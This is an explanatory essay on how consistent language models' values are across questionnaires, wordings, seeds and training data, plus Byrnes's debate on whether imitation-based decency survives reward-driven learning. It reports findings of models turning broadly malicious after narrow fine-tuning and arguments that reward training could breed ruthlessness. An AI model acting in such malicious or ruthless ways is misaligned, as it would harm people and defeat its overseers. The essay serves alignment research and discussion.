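Questionnaires may be a poor guide to how a model behaves. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), the values that models express on questionnaires often differ from those they show in open-ended conversation. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between models' questionnaire scores and their choices in scenarios. The correlation for people was 0.41, so people also show this gap.

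Models also agree less when they aren't answering as the default assistant. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports how seven models' answers shifted under conditions that varied politics, gender or education. On one standard questionnaire, at least six of the seven models shifted in the same direction in only 29 of 80 comparisons. If the directions were random, about 10 comparisons would show that much agreement, so the models had something in common, but far less than they did as default assistants.

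### Does one model keep the same values?

Rewording the questions hardly changes a model's overall profile. When Huang and colleagues used five wordings of the same instructions, the scores typically varied by 9.3 per cent of their average on the questionnaire and by 2.5 per cent on the scenarios.

Individual answers are much less stable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave three fairly small assistant models survey questions about American public opinion in five formats. Changing the format changed the answer on 28 to 51 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and the format. Reversing the order of the options caused the most changes. Many of the changes cancel out, so a model can have a steady profile across thousands of questions and still be unreliable on any one of them.

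Situations can also shift a model's value profile. Zhang and colleagues placed models in imagined situations that varied in economic hardship, social pressure, danger and deference to superiors. The values of power, excitement and pleasure shifted most. Universalism and benevolence hardly moved, which is encouraging because they concern other people's welfare. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they became 10 to 14 per cent less sensitive to most of these pressures but 13 per cent more sensitive to danger.

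### Same recipe, different random numbers

Developers can also make a language model's closest equivalent to an identical twin by repeating its training and changing only the seed. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

Liu and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how much values depend on the seed. They started from three pretrained models with seven or eight billion adjustable numbers each, which is small by current standards. They then trained them on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The share of Democratic answers in the training data ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and the team used five combinations of post-training methods. They scored each resulting model with

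agreement = *D* / (*D* + *R*),

where *D* is the number of its answers that match the Democratic majority and *R* the number that match the Republican one. A score of 0.5 means that the model favours neither party.

The team repeated all this with three seeds. The typical standard deviation between seeds was 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the method. At the upper end, two runs with the same model and method would typically differ by about 0.1.

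Changing the training data had a much larger effect. In one model, raising the share of Democratic answers in the data from 40 to 60 per cent raised the score from 0.26 to 0.72, several times the effect of changing the seed. All three models exaggerated the majority opinion in their data in this way when they answered directly, and did so less when they reasoned first.

To compare this with people, we would need individuals' scores on the same questions. If their standard deviation were 0.25, which is an invented figure, the spread between seeds would be 5 to 30 per cent of the human spread. By contrast, knowing one identical twin's personality still leaves about 88 per cent of the human spread in the other's. On these numbers, the language model would be a much narrower draw. The experiment also covers only one political dimension, in models that began from the same pretraining.

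Other work suggests that seeds sometimes matter more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same instructions with three seeds and tested them for common errors of human judgement. Some of these biases were nearly absent with one seed and much stronger with another. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that only two of 12 open models consistently became broadly malicious across seeds after narrow training. A developer who tried the training with only one seed could therefore misjudge whether it was dangerous.

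A few researchers have trained language models with different random seeds and compared their predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the models first became alike, then diverged, then slowly came together again. Larger models came together again faster, and small ones never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content. The study did not measure values, but values presumably show up mostly in the content.

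### Why Byrnes thinks language models behave decently

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that current models are decent because they imitate people, most of whom are not ruthless. The models therefore pick up human habits, including ordinary consideration for others, without anyone having to understand the social instincts behind those habits.

Post-training complicates this, because rewards for solved problems push a model towards whatever works. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes argued that post-training is still a thin layer on top of imitation. He cited a paper suggesting that when a reward-trained model gets an answer right the first time, the model it started from would usually have found that answer within 1,000 tries. The rewards would then have contributed about 10 bits of selection. An untrained network's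 chance of finding the answer might be one in 10¹⁰⁰, so pretraining would have contributed more than 300 bits. Byrnes added that he doesn't work at a leading laboratory and isn't sure how far to trust research done outside the leading laboratories.

He doesn't extend this explanation to brain-like AGI, which would learn by pursuing rewards rather than by imitation. In his view, Claude's good behavior isn't evidence either way about such a system.

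He also doubts that the manners would survive if language models became much more inventive. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years with no new human text. People invented science and industry under similar conditions, but he thinks that language models as we know them would fail to do anything comparable. To succeed, they would have to keep rewriting their own networks as they learned, and something would have to decide which changes to keep. If changes were kept because they brought results, the inherited decency would gradually fade. For example, if each round of learning replaced 5 per cent of what a model still retained from people, only about 8 per cent of the original would remain after 50 rounds.

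### Could the decency last?

Optimists reply that the inherited character could guide the new learning. Shapira described their view as a friendly Claude that stays in control as the system grows more powerful, and rejects harmful plans as they come up. One researcher who put a similar case to Byrnes thought it more than 50 per cent likely that careful character training would keep such systems decent, though he was less sure about superintelligence. He pointed out that people often set goals that fit their values and get better at reaching them. They may also notice when success starts to conflict with those values. For example, a doctor can become a far better hospital manager and still care about patients.

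If so, the calculation above is misleading, because what replaces the old 5 per cent could be just as decent. Byrnes answers that an AI's existing judgement can't be the final test of its new ideas, because without some check against reality, errors would pile up and the system would get worse. But such a check could test whether a bridge stands up without rewarding the engineer for cheating the suppliers. The dispute therefore depends on whether developers can reward competence over long periods without also rewarding ruthlessness, and neither side has demonstrated its answer.

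Another reader asked why a model couldn't learn to learn as people do by imitating them, and so acquire human inventiveness along with human restraint. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the process that turns the first Joe into the second. If he is wrong, imitation could take decent systems much further than he expects.

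In a forum version of *the persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues leave open how far models will still behave like characters as developers use more reinforcement learning (training by reward). A commenter noted that in the scenario *AI 2027*, such training starts to change the AI's goals significantly once it takes more computing power than pretraining. Byrnes thinks computing power is the wrong measure, because a long attempt at a task may reveal only whether it succeeded, while every word of pretraining text provides some information.

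### Narrow, understood or neither

On present evidence, a language model's default character is the narrower draw. Models from rival companies resemble one another more than people do, and changing the random seed shifted the political leaning of small models much less than changing the training data did. But this evidence comes from questionnaires, imagined dilemmas and short training runs, and doesn't cover what a model does over months with real power.

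The spread of human values is better understood. Psychologists have studied its extremes, its causes and its effects on behaviour over whole lifetimes. But that knowledge would apply to a brain-like AGI only as far as its developers copied human drives faithfully.

No one appears to have repeated the whole training of a leading language model, including pretraining, and compared the values of the resulting models. A few repeats would also reveal little about rare outcomes. If one training run in 100 produced a dangerous character, there would be a 97 per cent chance that none of three runs did. Developers would need 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

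Cost makes it unlikely that anyone will train a large language model many times to measure how much its values vary between runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of models and training data but didn't repeat them on several random seeds, because that would have taken far more computing power, even though each run was only brief extra training on a finished model. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a brain-like AGI, its developers could afford hundreds of runs. They might be able to measure the spread of its values much better than anyone has measured a language model's, if they had a safe way to test the results.
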